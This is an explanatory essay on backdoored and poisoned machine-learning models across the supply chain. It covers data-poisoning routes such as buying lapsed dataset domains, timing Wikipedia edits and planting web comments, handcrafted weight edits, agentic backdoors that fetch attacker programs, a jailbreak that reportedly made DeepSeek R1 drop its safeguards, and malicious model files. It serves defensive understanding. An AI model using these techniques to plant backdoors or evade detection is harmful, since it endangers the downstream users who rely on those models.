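# Poisoned machine-learning models in the supply chain, and why time can favour the attacker

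## What a poisoned model is and how models reach their users

A poisoned machine-learning model is one whose behaviour someone has deliberately corrupted by tampering with its training data, its training process or the finished model. The corruption can reach people who had no part in building the model, because most organisations download a model that somebody else trained or pay for access to one. Many also adapt the model and pass the result on. A model hub is a public site where people download models. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted over 2.5 million models in February 2026, according to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank.

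Security researchers borrowed the term "supply chain" from software to describe the sequence of people and organisations that handle a model before it reaches its users. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of supply chain. Training data corresponds roughly to the ready-made components that a program depends on, training code to source code, training to compiling, and the finished model to the program a customer installs. The analogy helps show where an attacker could step in, but it is a much worse guide to what anyone can check afterwards. A suspicious customer can often compile the same source code again and compare the results, but nobody can check a large model by training it again.

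### Weights, training and adapters

Nearly all current models are neural networks, which perform simple arithmetic in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of stored numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the output to the next layer. The stored numbers are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. A model consists of its weights and the code that carries out the arithmetic. An attacker can tamper with either part, as Microsoft pointed out in a February 2026 post on detecting backdoors.

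Training sets the model's weights. A program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across the whole dataset. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the desired output is the next word or word fragment. Nobody writes the rules the model follows. Training can encode any pattern in the data that helps reduce the error, including one that an attacker planted.

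Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific dataset. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the first paper on backdoor attacks of this kind, reports that image models of the time took weeks to train on many processors but only a few hours to fine-tune on one. An adapter needs even less computation. It is a small file of adjustments that are added to the original weights, written as W<sub>merged</sub> = W<sub>base</sub> + ΔW in *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026). *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the risk that a malicious ΔW can change what the model does while the base weights stay unchanged. Verifying the base model, however carefully, therefore does not verify the merged model.

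### From collected text to a working product

Suppose a company wants to build a language model and release its weights. It first collects text, mostly from the public web. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) for a model with 520 billion weights. Anyone who can post a web page, a forum comment or a code repository can publish text that the company may collect. Some public datasets are also distributed as lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy domains on the list and change what they serve.

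The company can defend against that last trick with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one character of the file does. If the dataset's publisher recorded a hash for each page, the company can discard any page that has changed since, but this won't catch pages that were already poisoned when the hashes were recorded. The company can also filter the text, though NIST warns that poisoned data in a corpus of this size may be very difficult to detect.

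Pretraining, the long first round of training on this text, happens inside the company, and the people who can interfere directly are employees with access to the data, the code or the saved weights. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that some attacks only require changing the order in which the data loads. Attackers can also tamper with training through software the company takes from others. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, found that Hugging Face's transformers library depends on 305 packages, while requests, a widely used Python library, depends on 14. Someone has interfered with a real training run at least once. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite reporting that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fired an intern for it in 2024.

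Colleagues of a malicious employee can catch crude damage to a model by comparing each saved copy of the weights with the logged results. Such damage causes a sudden jump in error, according to Banerjee and Aarne (2026) in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They worry more about someone who trains a poisoned version separately and swaps it in for the real file, and they recommend signing every saved copy. Outsiders have a much harder time checking the weights. Few can afford to retrain a large model, and the same code and data yield different weights each time. Zingg and colleagues conclude that even when a developer publishes weights, data and code together, users have no practical way to confirm that the weights came from that data and code.

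Next the company fine-tunes the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The data for this stage is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne think that companies, expecting attacks to come from outside, probably vet this data less strictly than web text. Outsiders can still poison the model if the company trains on users' thumbs-up ratings, because a group of users can systematically reward bad answers.

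The company then uploads the weights to a hub with a model card, a page that describes the model and its intended use. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that readers have to trust the card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found that a third had no card. Once the model is uploaded, whoever controls the publisher's account can replace it. In 2023 a researcher reported 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. An attacker without a stolen token can upload a poisoned copy under a name that resembles the company's.

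A downloader can defeat both tricks by comparing the file's hash with one that the company published elsewhere, or by checking a digital signature. But publishers used the hub's signing feature for fewer than 2% of models, according to studies from 2023 and 2024 that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. Such checks also miss any change made before publication, because they compare a file only with its source, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, which eight national cyber agencies issued jointly in March 2026.

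Many users use a derivative model, which somebody made by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or copying the original, instead of the original itself. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, across five generations. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations came directly from IBM's version. Quantizations are copies that store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Merging combines the weights of several models, sometimes on a home computer. Merges made up roughly 30% of the models on one well-known leaderboard when *Model Merging* (2026) came out.

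The numbers are far larger for popular models. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to a report quoted by Constellation Research, while Alibaba's own figure, in Fortune (2026), is above 300,000. Unsloth, a community account that publishes converted builds of other developers' models, is the third-largest starting point for derivatives, after Qwen and Google, so many derivatives are now built on a converted copy rather than the original release.

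Each of these intermediaries can alter the weights. Each conversion also rules out the easiest check, comparing file hashes, because a converted file has a new hash whether or not the converter was honest. Comparing the weights directly may not help either. In the *Similarity-Guided* experiments, a direct comparison between a compressed base model and its full-precision merged successor was uninformative because the formats differed.

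Finally, a business installs one of these copies in a product, along with serving code, a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into fragments) and a template that adds standing instructions to each user's message. Someone could have altered any of these as well. The product's users are the least able to check the model. If the provider keeps it closed, they can do little more than send prompts, score the answers against benchmarks and look for signs that the provider has switched models.

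### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger may be a phrase, a topic, a date or a pattern in an image. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present, such as writing insecure code.

Gu and colleagues define a backdoored model by two requirements. First, its accuracy on test data that the user has held back must be at least a*, the threshold below which the user would reject the model. Second, on every input that carries the trigger, it must give an output that the attacker chose and that differs from what an honestly trained model would give.

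A backdoored model can perform slightly worse than a clean one on ordinary inputs and still be accepted, because the buyer has no clean version to compare it with, only a score it must reach. People usually describe the ideal case, in which the backdoored model matches a clean one on every ordinary input.

Two measures follow: accuracy on clean inputs and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Take an email filter whose poisoned version lets through any dangerous message that contains a certain odd phrase. A researcher who knows the phrase tests a clean and a poisoned version on 10,000 ordinary messages, then on 500 dangerous messages with the phrase added. With invented figures, the results might be:

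| | Clean filter | Poisoned filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary messages sorted correctly | 9,620 of 10,000 (96.2%) | 9,600 of 10,000 (96.0%) |
| Dangerous messages with the phrase, marked safe | 20 of 500 (4%) | 485 of 500 (97%) |

The attack success rate is 97%. The 4% matters too, because a clean filter also makes mistakes and only the excess is due to the backdoor. The researcher needs to know the phrase to fill in the bottom row. The filter's buyer gets only the 96.0% and has no reason to find it suspicious. The buyer is also unlikely to come across the phrase by chance. If one ordinary message in a million contains it, a test of 10,000 messages has about a 1% chance of including it.

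### Three attacks that resemble a backdoor

The oldest poisoning attacks simply made a model worse. In 2008 researchers showed that they could ruin a spam filter by training it on junk mail stuffed with words from legitimate messages, after which it blocked real mail. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that standard performance metrics usually expose it, because accuracy falls across the board. (NIST also recognises targeted poisoning, which spoils the answers on a few inputs that the attacker picked in advance and needs no trigger.)

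Evasion attacks, which use inputs crafted to fool an untampered model, are harder to tell from backdoors because the two can look identical from the outside. Suppose a car's vision system classifies a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. If nobody has tampered with the system and the attacker worked out a sticker pattern that exploits a flaw in it, this is an evasion attack. If somebody trained the system to respond to the sticker, it is a backdoor, and the attacker could have chosen any sticker, including an inconspicuous one. For language models, the counterpart of an evasion attack is a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past the safeguards of an unpoisoned model. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to outlast any cure for evasion attacks, because evasion exploits a malfunction, while a backdoor uses a neural network's normal ability to recognise a property of an input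 and treat that input differently.

A model file can also contain malicious program code, which is a separate problem from a backdoor. Some file formats can hold executable instructions alongside the numbers, and loading such a file runs them. The code harms the computer that loads the file, and the weights may be clean. Malware scanners are the right first tool against this code, but they cannot detect a backdoor, because it contains no program code. NCSC New Zealand also describes attackers hiding fragments of malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not scan.

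### Who the attackers are, and what they want

An outsider who publishes poisoned data has the least control, because they don't know whether a developer will collect it, whether it will survive filtering, or how it will affect the model. Someone who uploads a poisoned model to a hub starts from finished weights and can test the backdoor before release, but has to persuade people to download the model. An insider can study the company's data filters and design around them, but must also get past code review, access restrictions and pre-release testing. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override those controls. Zingg and colleagues add the case of a malicious developer, who controls everything. If someone later finds the backdoor, the developer can say that the data was already poisoned when it arrived.

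A state can use any of these routes by recruiting an employee, breaking into a network or flooding public repositories with text. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, deterred mainly by the diplomatic consequences of getting caught. They leave out ordinary criminals because, they argue, ransomware pays better for less effort. That seems right for poisoned weights, but not for the whole supply chain, since the joint guidance describes a 2024 case in which a compromised AI library installed cryptocurrency miners on its users' machines.

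The triggers an attacker can use also depend on the attacker's access. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later inputs. But an attacker may not need to control the inputs if ordinary use supplies the trigger, such as a date or, in a scenario from Banerjee and Aarne, American coding conventions. The attacker does need that control when the trigger has to be added to an input, like the sticker on the sign.

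Banerjee and Aarne also divide attacks by purpose. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, while subversion makes it serve the attacker. Subversion includes consistent political bias, which repeated questioning can reveal, as well as backdoors and what they call secret loyalties, where a model advances the attacker's interests across many situations without any trigger. They judged that backdoors were already feasible but that models did not yet have the abilities a secret loyalty would need. Sabotage tends to show up in the next round of benchmarks, so the saboteur gains little by waiting, but a backdoor can stay inactive in a working product until someone supplies the trigger.

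An attacker who plants a backdoor before a model's release can leave it unused for months or years, and may be able to choose the day it activates. Meanwhile, the backdoor does not change, but detection methods improve and owners replace old models, so delay could favour either the attacker or the defender.

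## Planting a backdoor through training data

To plant a backdoor through training data, an attacker must get altered examples into a dataset that someone else collects, and the model must then learn the hidden rule from them. Learning the rule is the easy part, and even a very simple model is enough to show why.

### How a few examples teach a conditional rule

In its simplest form, the email filter has one weight for each word or phrase. It adds up the weights of everything in a message and blocks the message if the total is above zero. Each training message adjusts only the weights of the words and phrases it contains, by an amount that grows with the filter's error on that message.

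An attacker now adds some dangerous messages that contain an odd phrase, and labels them safe. Training on each one lowers the weights of all its words, including words such as "password" that do signal danger. Thousands of ordinary dangerous messages also contain those words, and training on them raises the weights again. Ordinary mail almost never contains the odd phrase, so the phrase's weight keeps falling until it is negative enough to outweigh everything else in the message. The filter adds that weight only when the phrase is present, so it treats other mail as before.

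This takes few poisoned examples. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a typical dangerous message has a total of +4, which the standard logistic formula turns into a 98% probability of danger, and that the largest possible nudge is 0.1. If the other weights stay where they are, about 50 poisoned examples lower that probability to 50% for a dangerous message with the phrase, and about 130 lower it to 12%. These counts are the same whether the training set holds ten thousand other messages or ten billion, because none of the others changes the phrase's weight.

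For models in general, the quantity that training reduces is a weighted sum of two errors:

L(θ) = (1 − ε) · L<sub>clean</sub>(θ) + ε · L<sub>poison</sub>(θ)

Here θ stands for all the model's weights, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and the two terms are the average errors on clean and poisoned examples. Even if ε is one in a million, training can bring the poison term close to zero without raising the clean one. The poison term would be negligible if the two terms conflicted on the same inputs, but they hardly ever do, because clean data contains almost no inputs with the trigger. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) describes the backdoor as a "secondary task" that the model learns alongside its main one. According to *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026), models generally learn poisoned examples more readily than clean ones.

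A real neural network has no spare weight for detecting the phrase. It has to use weights that also do other work, so the poison slightly disturbs ordinary behaviour. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) proved that, if the loss is smooth, the clean error rises only in proportion to ε², so a tenth of the poison causes a hundredth of the side effects. Training on clean data alone ends at a minimum of L<sub>clean</sub>, where the slope is zero. Poison moves the weights by about −εH<sup>−1</sup>g, where g is the slope of the poison term at that minimum and H measures how sharply L<sub>clean</sub> curves there. The move is proportional to ε, but because L<sub>clean</sub> is flat at the minimum, the error grows with the square of the move.

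The paper's training runs did not follow this rule exactly. The damage grew as a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. The runs used much more poison than a backdoor needs because they were meant to measure general degradation. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why backdoors are hard to notice than for predicting how much damage they do.

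*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) shows that the ability to learn features, which makes neural networks useful, also makes them easier to poison. It analyses mathematically a single artificial neuron trained on two clusters of points, after an attacker has shifted some points of one cluster by a distance α and relabelled them. A purely linear model can only tilt the boundary between the clusters, and the trigger strength α it needs grows as π<sup>−1/2</sup> as the poisoned fraction π shrinks. A neuron that can also learn a new feature turns that feature into a trigger detector, and α need only grow as π<sup>−1/4</sup>. An attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison therefore needs a trigger ten times stronger against the linear model, but only about three times stronger against the neuron that learns features. Small image networks showed the same gap.

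Gu and colleagues demonstrated the attack in 2017. They added a small pattern to copies of some training images, changed the labels on the copies and trained the network as usual. The attack worked on handwritten digits and then on traffic signs. The traffic-sign network passed the standard validation tests but classified photographs of real stop signs as speed limit signs when the signs had a Post-it note on them. The poisoned network had the same structure as a clean one and differed only in the values of its weights.

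Clean data even helps the attacker, because it teaches the model when to omit the payload. *SilentCall* (2026) describes experiments that planted a backdoor for hidden tool calls, which are unrequested actions a model takes in other software. The backdoor stayed hidden only if the poisoned examples did not outnumber the benign ones.

### Reaching data that nobody hands over

The attacker in the 2017 experiments already held the training data, because the victim had outsourced the training. An outsider has to put poisoned data on the web and hope that a developer collects it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this without relying on luck.

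One way to poison training data is to buy lapsed domains that still appear in a dataset's list of addresses of captioned images. In 2023, for $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which list roughly 400 million and 700 million images. Domains can lapse even before a list is published. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on lapsed domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

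To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They served no images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own computers by replacing 1,000 of LAION-400M's images, or 0.00025%, and training a model on the result. The model misclassified the picture they had picked in advance 60% of the time. (This was targeted poisoning, so it shows how much influence the domains give an attacker, not how well a backdoor would work.)

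Their other attack depends on timing. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and publishes complete copies of itself, which developers use for training. The copying software went through English articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within half an hour. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. An edit made shortly before an article was copied would stay in that copy permanently, even if a volunteer removed it from the live page minutes later.

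Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They made no edits, and they did not expect anyone to poison that many articles, because Wikipedia blocks vandals and limits how fast people can edit. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the domain trick on two of the datasets. The only suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator serving advertisements.

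Dataset builders have fixed part of the problem since then. Six of the ten datasets now include a hash of each image, and the most popular download tool has an option to check them. Three datasets released after the warning came without hashes. Checking hashes strictly also discards a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly, mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded the rest. For Wikipedia, the paper proposes copying articles in random order over 24 hours, or holding each copy back for a day to include volunteers' corrections. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report that they adopted either fix.

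Most text for language models now comes from general web crawls, which an attacker can reach through comment sections. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often poisoned comments would end up in training data, without posting any. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their saved copies and ran the pages through the software that prepared Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the language and quality filters.

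Multiplying these figures gives a 0.13% probability that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. Most of the failures are pages with no comments, which an attacker would skip. Of the comments an attacker managed to post, about 4% would end up in the training data (0.719 × 0.055). That is probably an overestimate, since many sites have defences against bots that do not show in a saved page.

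### How many poisoned documents it takes

Whether such odds are good enough depends on how much poisoned data an attack needs. In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, typically 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning a fixed share would require more poisoned text and become less practical. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Their experiment, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, was the largest of its kind at the time.

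The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model read about 20 tokens of text per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found makes the best use of a given amount of computing power. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and trained three models for each combination, for a total of 72.

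The payload was harmless and was meant only to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant. They had each model continue 300 texts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the results. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

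With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The largest model had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this made no visible difference. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the shares work out as follows:

| | 600 million weights | 13 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
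| Poison in 250 documents | 420,000 tokens | 420,000 tokens |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed for a 0.1% share | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of this length to poison the largest model at the old rate of 0.1%.

Souly and colleagues checked the result in other settings. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. This took about the same number of poisoned batches whether they started from an early, middle or nearly final version of the model, so its earlier training on clean text offered no protection. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to do the same. With between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80%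 of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

These results fit the email filter example, in which clean emails do not change the trigger's weight. So do two other findings. When the researchers made each training step 16 times as large, the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate fell from 90 to 20. When they put many poisoned examples in the same batch, the attack required more of them in total. Each batch adjusts the weights only once, and Souly and colleagues suspect that success depends on the number of adjustments that include at least one poisoned example.

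Seddik and Seddik propose their trigger detector as a mechanism behind the near-constant number, but it explains only part of the finding, because in their model a smaller poisoned share still requires a stronger trigger. The number is also not strictly constant. In the fine-tuning experiments it seemed to grow with the size of the dataset, though extremely slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the size's logarithm.

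If an attacker needs only 250 documents, getting them into the training data looks much easier. English Wikipedia has around seven million articles, so 250 of them are about 0.004%, far below the 6.5% that Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could poison. Graf and colleagues calculated that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages to get 250 poisoned comments into a training set, which automated posting could manage. But 250 comments may not be enough, because they averaged 37.5 words, a small fraction of the length of the documents in the 250-document experiment. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this, the rewriting removed gibberish of the kind that Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of planted factual claims survived.

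### Harder triggers and more dangerous payloads

Gibberish is one of the simplest payloads, since the model only has to stop making sense. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviour would need more poison, and whether the pattern would hold in models much larger than 13 billion weights. They measured their main models straight after pretraining. In smaller tests, further training removed much or nearly all of the backdoor that made models switch to German.

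Experiments from 2026 support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, though the number needed varies enormously with what the model has to learn. *SilentCall* reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, in which the numbers of poisoned and benign examples were varied separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. Working backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The amount of benign data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the GPT-3.5 experiments, so this is a narrower test.

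Larger models may need fewer poisoned examples to learn a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares poisoned adapters for two models of the same family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. The larger model learned the backdoor from fewer examples and was slightly more accurate on clean inputs. The evidence is thin because the comparison uses only three or four runs at each of the lower counts of poisoned examples and one run at each of the higher counts.

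A complicated trigger is less likely to be set off by accident, but teaching it to a model takes more poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers made of one to ten strings, where the payload should appear only if the input contains all of them. With nine strings, some runs failed even with 10,000 training examples, and with ten strings, most did.

The most serious payload so far comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that types commands into a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, and so change what the attack does long after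 the model's release without changing the backdoor.

With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest agent issued the command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols. The victim's own request can include the file path, so the attacker doesn't have to place anything where the agent will read it. Both figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. That measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it overstates how reliably the backdoor works. The poisoning was not apparent from the models' scores on ordinary tasks.

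Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how some system worked, were far more effective than sample conversations that acted it out, which reached only 3.2% with the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that prose gives the model a belief it can apply in new situations, whereas later training easily overwrites an imitated pattern of conversation. Prose is also harder for a developer to filter because it has no distinctive format.

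But 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 documents and used the rare string, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that had reliably produced gibberish. Part of the difference may come from later clean training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the payload's effect. Hu and colleagues did not try the more effective file-path trigger at these lower amounts. Because all their models were trained on the same amount of text, the experiment doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share mattered.

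The figure of 250 documents applies to a simple trigger and a simple payload, and may not hold for more complex backdoors. Even the command in this experiment is a fixed string that the model can memorise. Hu and colleagues consider it an open question whether poisoned web text could teach a coding model to write subtle security flaws suited to each program it works on.

### Did DeepSeek R1 learn a jailbreak from public text?

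All of these attacks took place in laboratories. The best-known claim that poisoned text reached a commercial model concerns R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) reported in *Poison in the Pipeline*, a post for the AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN, that a single prompt could make R1 drop its safeguards. The prompt mentioned Pliny, a pseudonymous author of jailbreaks, and told R1 to "liberate" itself as Pliny had liberated other models. Pliny had published jailbreaks for more than 25 models in a public code repository. Because the prompt worked without a web search, they concluded that R1 must have been trained on that repository.

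DeepSeek may well have trained R1 on the repository, because developers routinely train on public code repositories, but the evidence is weak. The post shows no training data, no comparison with other prompts and no confirmation from DeepSeek. One of its two authors wrote the jailbreaks in question, and 0DIN promotes its security scanner on the same page. Social media posts about Pliny could also have led R1 to comply, or its safeguards might have failed against any prompt of this type. 0DIN could have tested this by putting an invented name in the prompt, or by checking whether R1 could complete passages from the repository word for word.

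A similar claim about Alibaba's Qwen has a simpler explanation. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks attributes that case to the chatbot's search tool, which he says fetched Pliny's text from the web while the chatbot was answering. That would be an attack on the model's input and would not involve poisoned training data. This explanation cannot account for R1's behaviour if its search function was off, but the post is the only evidence that it was.

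Even if R1 was trained on the repository, this would not be a planted backdoor. Pliny published the jailbreaks openly for people to use, and the post contains no evidence that anyone put them there to get them into R1's training data. The developer would have collected hostile text by accident, and somebody later noticed a side effect.

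## Tampering with finished models and model files

An attacker who holds a finished model can change its weights until it behaves as they want, test it and upload it, without having to get poisoned text past anyone's filters. They can also leave the weights alone and alter something distributed with them, such as the code that loads the model or the template that wraps each prompt. Attackers used this second method in the best-documented cases of 2026.

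### Changing the weights

The easiest way to change finished weights is to train them further. The attacker writes both the ordinary and the poisoned examples, and can keep adding examples and retesting until the backdoor works. In the GPT-3.5 experiments by Souly and colleagues, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough.

A poisoned adapter comes from the same kind of training but needs a much smaller file. LoRA, the most common type, stores the change to a layer's weights, ΔW, as the product of two narrow grids of numbers. For a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights (about 16.8 million), the grids might measure 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, for a total of about 131,000 numbers, or less than 1% of the layer. The adapter experiments in *Token-Level Generalization* showed that such files can hold a backdoor. A user can undo the change by removing the adapter, unless somebody has already merged it into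 the model. The merged file holds only the sums of the original weights and the adapter's changes, and nobody can tell from those sums alone how much of each one came from the adapter.

Both methods still involve training. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) showed that a supplier can also write a backdoor directly into the weights of a model that somebody else trained honestly. Most researchers had previously assumed that a backdoor required poisoning the data or the training code.

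The method exploits parts of the network that contribute little to its answers. Some artificial neurons, the units that add up weighted numbers in each layer, respond to meaningful patterns such as wheels or faces. Others respond to fairly arbitrary patterns and have little effect on the later layers. The attacker looks for neurons that the network can do without and that react slightly differently when an image contains the trigger. The attacker then raises the weights leading into these neurons to widen that difference, and the weights leading out of them to connect them to the desired answer. For example, if such a neuron outputs 0 for ordinary images and 10 for images with the trigger, a weight of 3 between it and the "speed limit" answer adds 30 to that answer's score only when the trigger is present.

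Hong and colleagues tried this with four network designs on four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and faces of public figures (PubFigs). The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time in every result they reported, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by about three percentage points at most. They needed 50 to 250 sample images and none of the original training data, while the poisoning attacks they used for comparison altered 5–20% of the training set. The edits took a few minutes on the smaller networks and about an hour on the most complex one.

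The 96% figure covers only the combinations that worked. For the two deepest networks, the paper gives results for only one of its four trigger designs and leaves the rest blank, either because the trigger didn't suit the images or because both handcrafting and poisoning failed. On the object and face datasets, the attacker also had to adjust the trigger to fit the network.

A handcrafted backdoor can also resist clean fine-tuning. Training changes a weight only when a signal passes through it, so the attacker sets the chosen neurons to stay inactive on ordinary images. Five passes of fine-tuning on clean images lowered the attack success rate by up to about 11 percentage points, compared with up to 16 for backdoors made by poisoning. When the defender first removed filters that were inactive on clean images, the handcrafted backdoors survived better than the poisoned ones on house numbers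 but worse on CIFAR-10. Hong and colleagues accept that fine-tuning will always succeed if it goes on long enough, because it then amounts to training a new model.

Hong and colleagues also argued that no defence could stop every backdoor of this kind, because the attacker can change any weight by any amount and test the edits against known defences before delivering the model. For example, enlarging the trigger reduced one detector's detection rate on the digit models to 10% or less. But they added that for any single backdoored network, some defence exists that would detect it. This matters for timing because an attacker cannot adapt a released model to later detectors.

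All of these networks were image classifiers and tiny by current standards. Researchers have since edited the weights of language models directly too. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lists such edits alongside data poisoning and fine-tuning as known ways to plant a backdoor. Each method produces a file of numbers that looks like any other model file.

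### Code that runs when a model loads

Some model files run code as soon as someone loads them. Python's pickle format, for example, stores a model's weights as instructions for rebuilding them in memory, and an attacker can add code to those instructions. The security company Rapid7 found attackers using pickle-based model files on Hugging Face to install remote access trojans, which are programs that let an attacker control the victim's computer.

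A model's repository can also contain ordinary Python files. New model designs often require code that the standard software lacks, so Hugging Face's libraries have a setting, trust_remote_code, that lets downloaded code run. A user who turns it on runs whatever the uploader wrote. The attack doesn't use the weights, so the attacker may leave them out.

Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes a campaign that began in September 2026. The company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. People had downloaded them more than 32,000 times. The most popular one accounted for 28,412 of those downloads by 28 October and contained no neural network. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner and disguised it as a Linux system process. Some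 versions also gave the attacker remote access.

Hugging Face removed the first accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. Pluto warned against counting downloads as infections. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000, which suggests that few machines mined for long. Nine machines, probably in the same cluster, once started mining together and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

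In such a case, the attacker relies on the name to get the file onto a victim's computer. In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its model card almost word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), a file in the repository fetched and ran a program that steals information from Windows machines. When Hugging Face removed the repository, it was among the hub's top trending ones and had over 200,000 downloads. An attacker can fake the popularity that many users treat as a sign of safety. Claw Times reports that most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository appeared to be automatically generated, and that HiddenLayer thought the download count might be inflated too.

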